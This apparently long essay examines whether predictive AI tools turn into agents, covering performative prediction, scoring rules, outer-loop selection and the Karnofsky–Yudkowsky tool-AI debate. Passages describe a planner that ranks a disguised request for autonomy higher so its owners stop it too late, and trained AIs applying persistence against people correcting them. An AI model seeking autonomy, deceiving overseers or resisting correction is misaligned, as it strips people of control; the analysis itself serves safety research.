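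The forecasting results also concern a limited kind of agency, in which a model chooses what information to gather. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a continuum of forecasting systems, from fixed statistical models to research agents that gather their own evidence from the open web. Even these research agents need only produce a forecast, so a firm could let its predictor search freely without allowing it to trade.

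Gwern answers that there are only layers between a program and its surroundings, with no sharp boundary, and that a system can do more if it controls more of them. This is most convincing for experiments, because a test order is a trade that also yields information about the market. It is much less convincing for buying a supplier and cutting its output, which would teach the predictor very little for the money. Better prediction is therefore a strong reason for firms to let a system direct its own research, some reason to let it run small experiments, and hardly any reason to let it run the business.

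### The proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can

Gwern also offers a short general proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool at any task. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it behave as a tool, and it can do better than the tool whenever other actions would help.

Gwern attaches two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn where it should stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. A further condition is that the agent must be able to survive exploring. Legg's agent with the two unmarked doors could lose everything on its first choice, and a trading program that learns about very large orders by placing them could bankrupt its owner before it could use what it learned. A tool that learned from other firms' bankruptcies would not face that risk.

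Learning when not to act is also hard. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and had language-model agents forecast 330 events. A blank answer scored zero, a confident correct answer scored 1, and a confident wrong one scored −1, so any agent could have guaranteed itself a zero by leaving every question blank. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still finished below zero in their standard software. GPT 5.5 started with the best forecasts and improved throughout. The other models also rose above zero when the researchers gave them better software, with forecasting guidelines and a structured memory. An agent benefits from the option to abstain only if it can tell when to use it, and as of spring 2026 some capable models could not do so reliably.

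Even when its conditions are met, the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas firms choose among existing products. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, may need much more computing power to train, and sometimes need more data. A company might therefore get a better tool than agent for the same money. Gwern expects the balance to shift towards agents as computing power and datasets grow.

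The proof also leaves out the person using the tool. A manager with a good predictor can take every action an agent could, only more slowly. Any advantage from removing the manager must therefore come from speed, cost or error rates, so the dispute again depends on the economic argument.

### Planners that recommend more autonomy for themselves

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong describes how a tool might contribute to the shift from tools to agents. He imagines asking a very capable planning tool for the best way to achieve some goal with its owner's resources, which include money, energy, influence and the tool itself. If the tool is more capable than anyone else available, the best plan for almost any goal may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan might not be stated in those terms, and could instead involve copying the tool's software into another system,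 or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

Armstrong adds a more troubling version, in which the tool ranks plans by their chance of success if someone adopts them. One plan asks openly for autonomy and resources, while another asks for the same things under a description that everyone will like. The tool predicts that people would stop the honest plan halfway through but would stop the disguised one only when it was too late. It therefore ranks the disguised plan higher, and so produces a deception even though it has no aim of deceiving anyone.

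One commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent "already is an agent by definition". Another replied that it might only be listing plans in order of quality. The reply is correct under the definitions used here, because this system leaves every action to its owner. The objection still has some merit, because the tool and the agent differ only in the last step, as in Karnofsky's two definitions.

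Other commenters doubted that a tool would ever get that far. If someone asks a route planner for the way to a nearby town, it returns a route, and nothing leads it to search for anything more ambitious. Armstrong answers that a route planner's search is limited because people narrowed it in advance, and that doing this safely for a very general planner is the hard part. This seems right, and it limits the argument to planners that search widely and have enough information about themselves to include themselves in their plans.

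Within those limits, the planner could make this recommendation without deceiving the firm. Suppose the trading firm asks its planner how to earn more from the same capital, and the manager's approval takes nine minutes out of every ten. "Let the program trade without approval" would be a good answer, and a human consultant who applied Amdahl's law might give it too.

### Long tasks and persistence

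The arguments so far are about people deciding to build agents. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers who train a system to do hard, long tasks will get something like an agent, whether or not they intend to. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares calls the ability to complete long projects and the appearance of having wants "two sides of the same coin". "Wanting" here refers only to behaviour and means much the same as goal-directedness. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

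The connection exists because nobody can plan a long project completely in advance. A team developing a drug cannot write down what it will do after every possible experimental result, so something has to notice each setback and find another way forward. If every setback sent the project off towards a different aim, it would never finish. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the point in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They allow that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease with a few lucky discoveries about drugs, but think a cure for ageing would need an AI that was dogged, strategic and able to set up its own experiments. Companies will train AIs to solve ever harder problems because the solutions are valuable, and on this argument that training will also make the AIs persistent.

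Soares makes a second claim and admits to offering even less support for it. A system may persistently pursue an outcome other than the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. If an AI had similarly indirect aims, it would apply its skill at getting around obstacles to people who tried to correct it.

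The connection between long tasks and wanting is partly true by definition. If wanting means returning to a target despite obstacles, then anything that completes a long, obstructed task must want something. But the wanting may belong to the whole system rather than to the model alone. Critics point out that a scaffold can prompt a model for a plan, carry out the first step, and prompt it again with the result and a reminder of the goal, repeating this until the task is done. The model may have no goal of its own in this arrangement, since changing the line that states the goal is enough to make it plan for something else just as well.

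It matters whether a system's persistence comes from its scaffold or from its training. People can read and rewrite a scaffold, whereas persistence trained into the model is harder to inspect and might be directed at the wrong goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated effort from ability by having models build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. They scored each model by dividing its improvement over random choices by the improvement it would have achieved by using its abilities fully. If random two-block towers averaged 15 centimetres, full use of a model's abilities would give 18, and the model managed 17, it would score two-thirds. Most of the eight models fell short of full effort, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger job. Encouraging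 prompts helped only somewhat, and a model's score was fairly consistent from task to task. This suggests that the prompt supplied the goal, but the amount of effort depended largely on the model.

Other results show that models can depend on outside support. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones over very long runs. All of them tended to drift further from the original goal when the task required them to adapt over a long period. In the news-replay experiment, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted their forecasts on day one and then only advanced the calendar, until Goel and colleagues added instructions encouraging them to update. GPT 5.5 worked through about 3,700 turns in a single run. So a prompt can supply some of the persistence a model lacks, and models differ in how much they need.

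If Soares's claim is right, more persistent models should do better on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compares models' scores on simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability with their success at repairing real software. Scores on one adaptability test had a 0.95 correlation with repair success, but this result is preliminary. Stronger models also tend to do better on almost every test, so general ability could explain much of the correlation.

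The critics' reply works best if a model's abilities come mainly from imitating people and its persistence comes from a loop that engineers wrote by hand. It weakens if developers train the model directly on whether long tasks succeed. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a small example of what such training does. A language model may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and still steer it to a different punchline, because reinforcement learning penalised swearing.

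Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) describes it as instrumental in building agents that browse the web, use tools and run code, usually after a first phase of supervised learning. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it widely adopted but explains that training on long tasks remains difficult because, when an agent succeeds after hundreds of steps, it is hard to tell which steps contributed to the success. The critics' reply is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, but none of this shows that agents trained to persist will pursue goals that nobody chose.

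### How much agency buyers want

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that there is a market for agents but doubts that it rewards ever more agency. In a talk, *Will AI end everything?* (2023), Grace gives the example of a couple hiring a wedding planner. They would like the planner to choose good flowers and music, but probably not to start fixing the family's quarrels to improve the seating arrangement. Economic forces may therefore favor systems with some agency over those with none or a great deal.

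Grace sets out the reasoning more fully in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Goal-directedness is valuable because a customer can name an objective and leave the planning to the system. But customers cannot state exactly what they want, and the harder a system pursues the stated objective, the more any mistake in it harms them. For example, customers would welcome a thermostat that found a better heating schedule, and perhaps one that also controlled the windows. But as thermostats became more ambitious, most customers would stop paying long before one upgraded the house, funded research and built a mining empire to keep one room at the right temperature.

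Much useful work may require little goal-directedness. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without searching for new ways to get houses tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more goal-directed. Employers also often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unexpected ways.

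The wedding example may appeal partly because most planners would be bad at family diplomacy. If one were known to be brilliant at it, some couples would ask for help, and Grace grants that this could change what people want. Companies already pay their chief executives to find unexpected ways to succeed. The moderate level of agency that buyers prefer may therefore rise as systems become more capable and people come to trust them. This would not turn every product into an agent, and Grace expects only some systems to become agents.

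If Grace is right about buyers, the most extreme danger becomes less likely, because fewer systems would treat every resource in the world as a means to one end and more would behave like someone trying to make a company profitable. This is only partly reassuring, since buyers will pay to avoid harm to themselves, but much of the harm may fall on others. An investor wants a trading program that does not lose money or attract prosecutors, but gains nothing by stopping it from legally driving a rival's supplier out of business. Grace accepts that markets would probably produce more agency than is best for society.

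People are only moderately agentic, and Grace would begin to worry about an AI system at about the human level. The trader Coscia did not need to be a perfect maximiser of anything to mislead the market with fake orders. A moderately agentic program could also do considerable damage if it had ordinary human persistence, far greater speed and many copies.

Growth could also favour systems that few buyers originally wanted. Grace notes that systems with long-term goals are more likely than those with short-term goals to still be around and accumulating resources in fifty years. Over that period, a fund that earned 10 per cent a year and reinvested all of it would grow to about 117 times its original size, while one that paid out half its earnings would grow to about 11 times. No real fund could count on compounding undisturbed for that long, but a small minority of programs built to reinvest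 everything could still end up controlling most of the money.

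## The view that prediction alone can come to steer events

Some researchers think a predictor could come to steer events even if a firm uses it only to publish forecasts, keeps its manager, and never adds a rule that picks the most profitable action. This is claim (b), that training itself can lead the predictor to influence what it predicts, because people act on forecasts and its score depends partly on what they do. Whether that happens depends mostly on how developers train the system and choose between versions of it.

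### A forecast that changes its own outcome

In a hypothetical example, a newspaper publishes a forecast of the chance of a run on a bank, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank cannot pay them. A high figure frightens depositors into withdrawing, and a low one reassures them. The figures below are invented.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run once people have read it | Expected squared error |
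|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 36% | 0.23 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 0.14 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

Forecasts of 20, 60 and 98 per cent would each be exactly right once published. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point. At least one must exist if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the true chance. Economists reached this result in the 1950s, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). But there can be several fixed points, and accuracy alone does not determine which one a forecaster should publish.

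The expected score differs between the two fixed points. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures inaccuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and a forecaster can reduce it only by changing the event's probability. This second term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at the lower fixed point and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 at the upper one, about an eighth as much. A system that selects forecasts for their expected score will therefore announce the run, and the run will almost certainly happen.

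Under squared error, an accurate forecast scores better the more certain the outcome is, whether that outcome is good or bad. If 2 per cent were also a fixed point, it would score as well as 98. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar bank with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, where 10 and 90 tie and both score better than 60. Other scoring rules favour one outcome, as the essay *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves. If p is the forecast chance of a run, one such rule gives a score of 2p − p² if the run happens and −p² if it does not. A forecaster with no influence still does best by reporting the true chance, but an accurate forecast of p scores p² on average, which is 0.04 at 20 per cent and 0.96 at 98. Under that rule, a run would score better than calm even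 if both were equally predictable.

### What ordinary training responds to

All of this assumes that something selects forecasts by their score. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, explores whether training does this. Its characters argue about a machine that can predict almost anything.

An intern points out that many questions have several self-fulfilling answers, so the machine must somehow choose among them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers towards what people have observed, and does not search for the answer that will score best. The forecasts could go round in circles or wander indefinitely without ever reaching a self-fulfilling answer. An economist compares the learning process to a prediction market, whose traders might tamper with the events they bet on. An engineer conjectures that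 pressure to reduce error could turn into pressure to increase it. Demski endorsed none of these characters, and partly meant the ending to suggest that all of them were wrong.

Demski later called one distinction critical: supervised learning and similar methods move a system towards the answer it should have given, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to good results, including any effect on the world. Yang (2024) found in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* that simulated traders trained with rewards can converge on a self-fulfilling crisis.

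The same distinction appears in the mathematics of the bank run. When the forecast p rises slightly, the expected squared error changes at the rate 2(p − q) + q′(1 − 2p), where q is the true chance and q′ is how far it moves for each unit of forecast. The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second term is the gain from pushing the event towards certainty, and it is the one that would produce steering.

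Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network in whatever direction would have reduced its error on the recorded examples. It treats each recorded outcome as a constant. The record shows whether the run happened, but not what depositors would have done after a different forecast. Training therefore leaves out the term q′(1 − 2p). Treutlein and Hudson analyse this kind of training in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A stop-gradient is an instruction that tells the software to treat a quantity as constant.

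Without that part, a system that starts by forecasting 40 per cent will learn that runs follow 36 per cent of the time, lower its forecast, and eventually settle at 20. One that starts at 80 will climb to 98. The outcome depends on whether the first forecast is above or below 60 per cent, and the better score at 98 has no effect on it. The system is therefore not searching for the most predictable future, but using it to run a newspaper would still be alarming, because an unlucky first forecast could end in a bank run.

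*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a sufficiently powerful predictor would learn how its output affected its surroundings, work out which forecasts were self-fulfilling, and output the one that would score best. In the essay's example, two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob spreads rumours about Alice and provokes the denunciation. If it predicts that Alice will support Bob, Bob tries to make peace and Alice does support him. The essay claimed that the system would output the forecast that led to the more predictable of these futures.

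The author has since retracted the argument. Suppose the model predicts the denunciation in 70 per cent of such cases and the reconciliation in 30 per cent, and people do whatever it predicts. The new data will then contain the same proportions. If w is the probability that the model gives to a denunciation, the gradient of the expected log score with respect to w is 0.7/w − 0.3/(1 − w), which is zero at w = 0.7. Training therefore leaves the proportions unchanged, however much easier one future is to predict. Further training will improve the model's predictions of the details within each kind of case, but will not shift probability from the harder kind to the easier.

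Selecting models by their results, however, could change what the office does. Suppose a model predicts denunciation 70 per cent of the time, with an average error of 0.5, and reconciliation 30 per cent of the time, with an average error of 0.1. Its overall average error is 0.38. A copy that predicted reconciliation 40 per cent of the time would have an average error of 0.34. Someone who repeatedly kept the better copy and tested variations of it would gradually turn the office towards reconciliation, without knowing why the scores were improving.

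The retraction does not rule out influence altogether. Its author still expects simpler fixed points, those the network can learn more easily, to receive more weight, and chance variations might accumulate. The user can also contribute. In the discussion of John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Demski describes someone who often asks the system what they will do next and often does it. The first predictions make this person's behaviour a little more regular. The system learns these regularities and its next predictions reinforce them, until the two settle into an unplanned, self-fulfilling pattern. Demski thinks the user and system together perform an optimisation that the learning algorithm alone does not.

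Lukas Finnveden, another participant in John_Maxwell's discussion, argued that if models' forecasts affected their training data, training would still favour models that find fixed points, because a model that could work out the consequences of its own forecasts would make fewer errors. John_Maxwell answered that a predictor cannot take its own forecast into account while forming it. This reply seems too strong, since a system might learn to guess roughly what its forecast will be. John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, considers how a predictor with only a vague outside view of itself could make self-fulfilling forecasts. Even so, Finnveden's argument shows only that training may favour models that find some fixed point. The calculation for Alice and Bob gives no reason to expect them to choose the one with the best score.

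Finnveden accepted that the problem probably would not arise for a model trained only on data it could not affect and then frozen. Some designs for safe oracles build on this by grading the system only on answers that nobody has seen.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical theory of such feedback. Machine learning usually assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), which depends on θ, the numbers that define the deployed model. For example, a lender that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A different model would have led to different rates and different repayment records.

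A model is stable if its use produces data on which no other model would have a lower error. Retraining it on that data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is scored on the data its own use produces. An optimal model may therefore do well partly because it has made the world easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. A forecaster that starts at 50 and retrains on the results will forecast 70, then 74, then 74.8, and approach 75. At 75 per cent, the forecast is stable and matches the true chance. The optimal forecast is 83.3 per cent, although the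 coin then lands heads only 76.7 per cent of the time. Its expected squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable forecast. The optimal forecast is almost seven points too high, but its expected error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly a change in the model changes the data, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds cut the distance at least a thousandfold. The proof also requires the error function to be smooth and strongly curved, and retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions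 is missing.

They also prove that under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small. A predictor that few people listen to would therefore gain little by steering events. This is reassuring for most present uses, but much less so for a forecaster that everyone listens to because of its long record of success.

When people respond abruptly to a forecast, retraining the model may never settle on a stable prediction. Suppose an event never happens if the forecast is at least 50 per cent and always happens if it is lower. A model retrained on the latest results will alternate between 0 and 100 per cent forever. Such abrupt responses are common wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin's public schools, which offer extra help to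 students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff. The likelihood that a student graduates jumps at that cutoff.

Farina and Perdomo show that such cases have a stable solution if developers may use a mixture of models. The result holds for any "no-regret" learning method, one whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If developers pick at random, for each forecast, from all the models the method has produced, the mixture is approximately stable however people respond. In the cutoff example, the models could give forecasts just above and just below 50 per cent. The event would then happen about half the time, and the best fixed forecast for those outcomes would have been about 50 per cent. Gradient descent is a no-regret method under standard conditions, which Farina and Perdomo think helps explain why such feedback loops do not usually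 run away.

Stability is weak evidence that the resulting world is predictable, let alone desirable. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, events it gives a 60 per cent chance happen 60 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated on outcomes it helps to shape but have the highest possible error once its influence on them is taken into account. In the bank example, a newspaper that always published 60 per cent would be perfectly calibrated and would have chosen the least predictable fixed point. This supports the retraction of *Predictors as Agents*, because a process that selected for easily predicted worlds would not settle at that point.

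Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers predictors that very strongly influence what they predict. Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, so that viewing time equals the video's quality plus some multiple of the prediction. If the quality is 1 and the multiple is 2, successive rounds of retraining give predictions of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, which continue to grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With a penalty of 4, each new prediction is (1 + 2 × the previous one)/5, so the predictions are 0, 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312, and they approach one third. They are now too low, but they are proportional to quality, so the site ranks its videos correctly.

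That conclusion depends on promotion helping every video equally. Hardt's equations also cover cases where it doesn't, in which the ranking can be wrong. If promotion multiplies by 3 for one video and 2 for another of the same quality, the predictions settle at one half and one third. The site will then promote the video whose audience is more easily led. It would favour suggestible viewers even though it was not trained to find them, and this may matter more to the public than whether the influence counts as goal-directed.

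### Why scoring rules that reward honesty can fail

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error and the log score both qualify. This guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption openly in 1956.

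Oesterheld and colleagues drop this assumption. They prove that for every rule that strictly rewards accuracy, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better than the fixed point. If people's responses vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the true chance, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero. The coin has only one fixed point, at 75 per cent, but a forecast of 83.3 per cent still scores best under squared error. In the bank table, announcing a run as certain scores better than the accurate forecast of 98 per cent, because the announcement removes about half of the remaining doubt.

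*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the result through betting. A trader who owns many contracts that pay out if a candidate wins has a stake in the election. If a higher price would make the candidate look stronger, it may be worth buying more contracts at a loss, because this raises the value of those the trader already owns. Maximising a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading in such a market. The essay concludes that oracles built to maximise such a score would "essentially act like agents".

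The distortions can be large. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each, and found the forecast with the best expected squared error in each situation. That forecast was on average 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the accurate fixed point, treating each set of five probabilities as a point in space. For yes-or-no questions, they designed scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small. But those rules reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on one might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every situation.

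Other researchers have looked for ways around the problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of scoring rules for yes-or-no forecasts that avoid rewarding manipulation in a model with audits. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, studies advisers who forecast the results of each action a client might take. An adviser rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to steer the client towards actions with predictable results. Hudson shows that making several advisers compete for a fixed total score removes this incentive.

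These results describe which forecast scores best, but a real system will produce that forecast only if some process searches for it. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining, gradient descent and no-regret learning all lead to fixed points or close to them. So the danger comes from combining an influential forecaster with a process that compares forecasts by their consequences.

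### How an outer loop can expose the incentive

Developers can add such a process without intending to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learning method responds to. A news site's predictor would make fewer errors if readers with unusual tastes left the site, which creates an incentive to drive them away. A learning method that accounts only for the current click doesn't respond to that incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the learning method could make the predictor respond to it.

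In one supervised test, a system predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting above 0.5 adds more than 0.25 to the current expected squared error and makes the next round easier. A system that minimizes only its current error should never do this.

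The researchers first trained systems by ordinary gradient descent, and these almost always passed. They then added population-based training, an outer loop that many developers use to find good settings. It trains several copies of a system at once and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, making small random changes to the settings. The performance measure was still prediction error. Yet in large populations, the systems often learned to predict more than 0.5, because copies that happened to make their own later predictions easier had lower errors when the outer loop compared them.

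A second test used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learning method to maximize only the current round's score, so the agent should have learned to defect. It did so without an outer loop, but with population-based training as the outer loop, it often learned to cooperate. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made this more likely.

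Surprisingly, it happened even when the outer loop compared the agents after every round, which left no time for an investment to pay off between comparisons. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to be collecting the benefit when the agents are compared. A control experiment supports this explanation and shows that telling a system to ignore the future is not a reliable safeguard. The experiment used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, with the same instruction to ignore the future but no outer loop. In three of five runs the system still ended up cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, because past and present moves were correlated in its data.

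The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive benefits, so the first gains no advantage when they are compared. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of only ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

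Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site, in which readers became more interested in whatever the site showed them and used the site more or less depending on whether they liked it. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, scoring every recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training only when accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker predictors could not exploit their influence on readers.

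Some of this change was inevitable because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would alter readers. Their evidence is the additional change caused by the outer loop. The systems were also tiny, and the tests made steering much easier to discover than it would be in a real market. Still, the results show that a system can switch from predicting to steering when developers change how they select it but keep the same measure of success.

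### Which commercial practices create the pressure

If a firm trains a predictor once on old records and then freezes it, the training creates no pressure to steer events, even if the forecasts influence people.

Most firms must retrain a predictor on new results as the world changes, and its own forecasts influence those results. Retraining can therefore lock in an accidental first forecast, as in the bank example, or favour audiences that are easily influenced, as on the video site. The theory gives little reason to expect the predictor to seek out the outcomes that score best. Firms can reduce this feedback by limiting how strongly each forecast drives decisions, or by keeping some data on cases where nobody saw the forecast.

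Choosing between models by their results in use comes much closer to steering. Suppose a firm deploys ten versions of its predictor, keeps the two that did best over a quarter, and builds the next ten from those. Its managers are doing by hand what population-based training does automatically. Selecting for accuracy favours versions that make customers more predictable, while selecting for revenue favours versions that influence customers in any way that makes money, even if the forecasts become less accurate.

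A/B testing, in which a firm gives two versions to different groups of users and keeps the better one, can reward a version for changing its users, depending on how long the test lasts and how often users switch versions. In an hour-long test, changing what users will want next month does not improve a version's results. If each group keeps the same version for half a year, a version that has made its users more predictable or more profitable will benefit from that change before the firm compares results. Moving users between versions every day would pass much of that benefit to the other version, as context swapping does, though the news-site simulation gives reason not to rely on it.

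This kind of selection is slow. A firm that picks the better of two versions every month makes twelve choices a year, often between versions whose results differ mostly by luck, while gradient descent may make millions of adjustments in a single training run. Human selection is therefore more likely to spread a crude habit, such as making alarming forecasts that keep subscribers reading, than to produce an elaborate plan. Selection would be much faster if a firm automated the comparisons and ran hundreds of versions at once. A trading firm could do this quite easily by giving each version its own account, letting it trade in sizes that move prices, and copying the versions that made the most money.

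## The view that powerful AI can remain a set of tools

On each of the views so far, a predictor becomes dangerous after people do more with it than read its forecasts. For example, a developer adds a line of code that executes the most profitable action, a manager lets trades go through without approval, or a firm keeps whichever versions scored best. Some writers think that people can avoid these steps even when AI is very powerful, and mostly will, because they can get nearly everything they want without them.

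### Karnofsky's default picture

The best-known version of this view comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He developed it in 2011 while debating Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in an exchange that became *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets a driver who dislikes it change the settings and ask again.

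Karnofsky sketched a far more powerful program with the same structure. It interprets what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each action on a list from a fixed body of data, scores the outcomes, and reports the action with the highest score. Only the prediction step would have to exceed what people and computers could already do. As sketched, the program does not collect more data, rewrite itself or act on its answer.

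In 2012 Karnofsky put the argument to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an essay that a reader excerpted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Armstrong quotes the two-step definitions from this essay. Karnofsky observed that nearly all software calculates an action separately from executing it, so a programmer can have the program display its answer instead. IBM's Watson, which answered questions on a television quiz show, could equally have listed its top answers with a score for each. He concluded that tools should be "our default picture" of advanced AI. He thought it was a category error to describe such a program as wanting something, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

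In the exchange with Tallinn, he called such a tool "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. His main fear was that a person would use it to take over the world. Tallinn worried more that someone might attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best action and carried it out. His example was a program that queries which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Tallinn also expected rival groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people.

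Karnofsky largely granted both points but doubted that sensible people would behave that way. Connecting Google Maps to one's car, he wrote, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies have since been eager to build self-driving vehicles, though he was right that it wouldn't be easy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts expect deployment of these vehicles to still be limited in 2030.

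By the end of their discussion, Karnofsky thought that he and Tallinn disagreed mostly about philosophy and how people would use such a system, and hardly at all about computer science. Tallinn put the chance at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent, that the first general AI would be a tool that had no side effects and that nobody used to create another kind of AI.

If Karnofsky is right, the trading firm's predictor will display a ranked list of trades and a manager will choose among them. The firm will let the program act alone only in narrow areas where a long trial has shown that the manager's review adds nothing. Firms routinely skipping the trial would count against his view, as would developers finding that they could not separate calculation from execution in the most capable systems.

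### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in 2012. He accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but argued that "just display the plan" is easy to say in English and much harder to implement. Karnofsky's sketch goes through every possible action. A planner good enough to matter cannot do this because there are far too many, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. The planner has to search selectively, predict where each candidate leads and rank the results, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for. Hard problems also require original research. Anyone can check a given solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the cube, but it took about thirty years of work to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position.

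The danger then lies in the plan, whoever carries it out. Suppose the tool prints a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can tell by reading the sequence how the protein will fold, so a doctor who uses it trusts the tool as completely as if the tool had acted alone. Developers might respond by making the tool favour plans that people understand or like, but it would then be searching for text that has a certain effect on its reader. One commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

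Yudkowsky also denied that advice is the normal job of software. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they look at.

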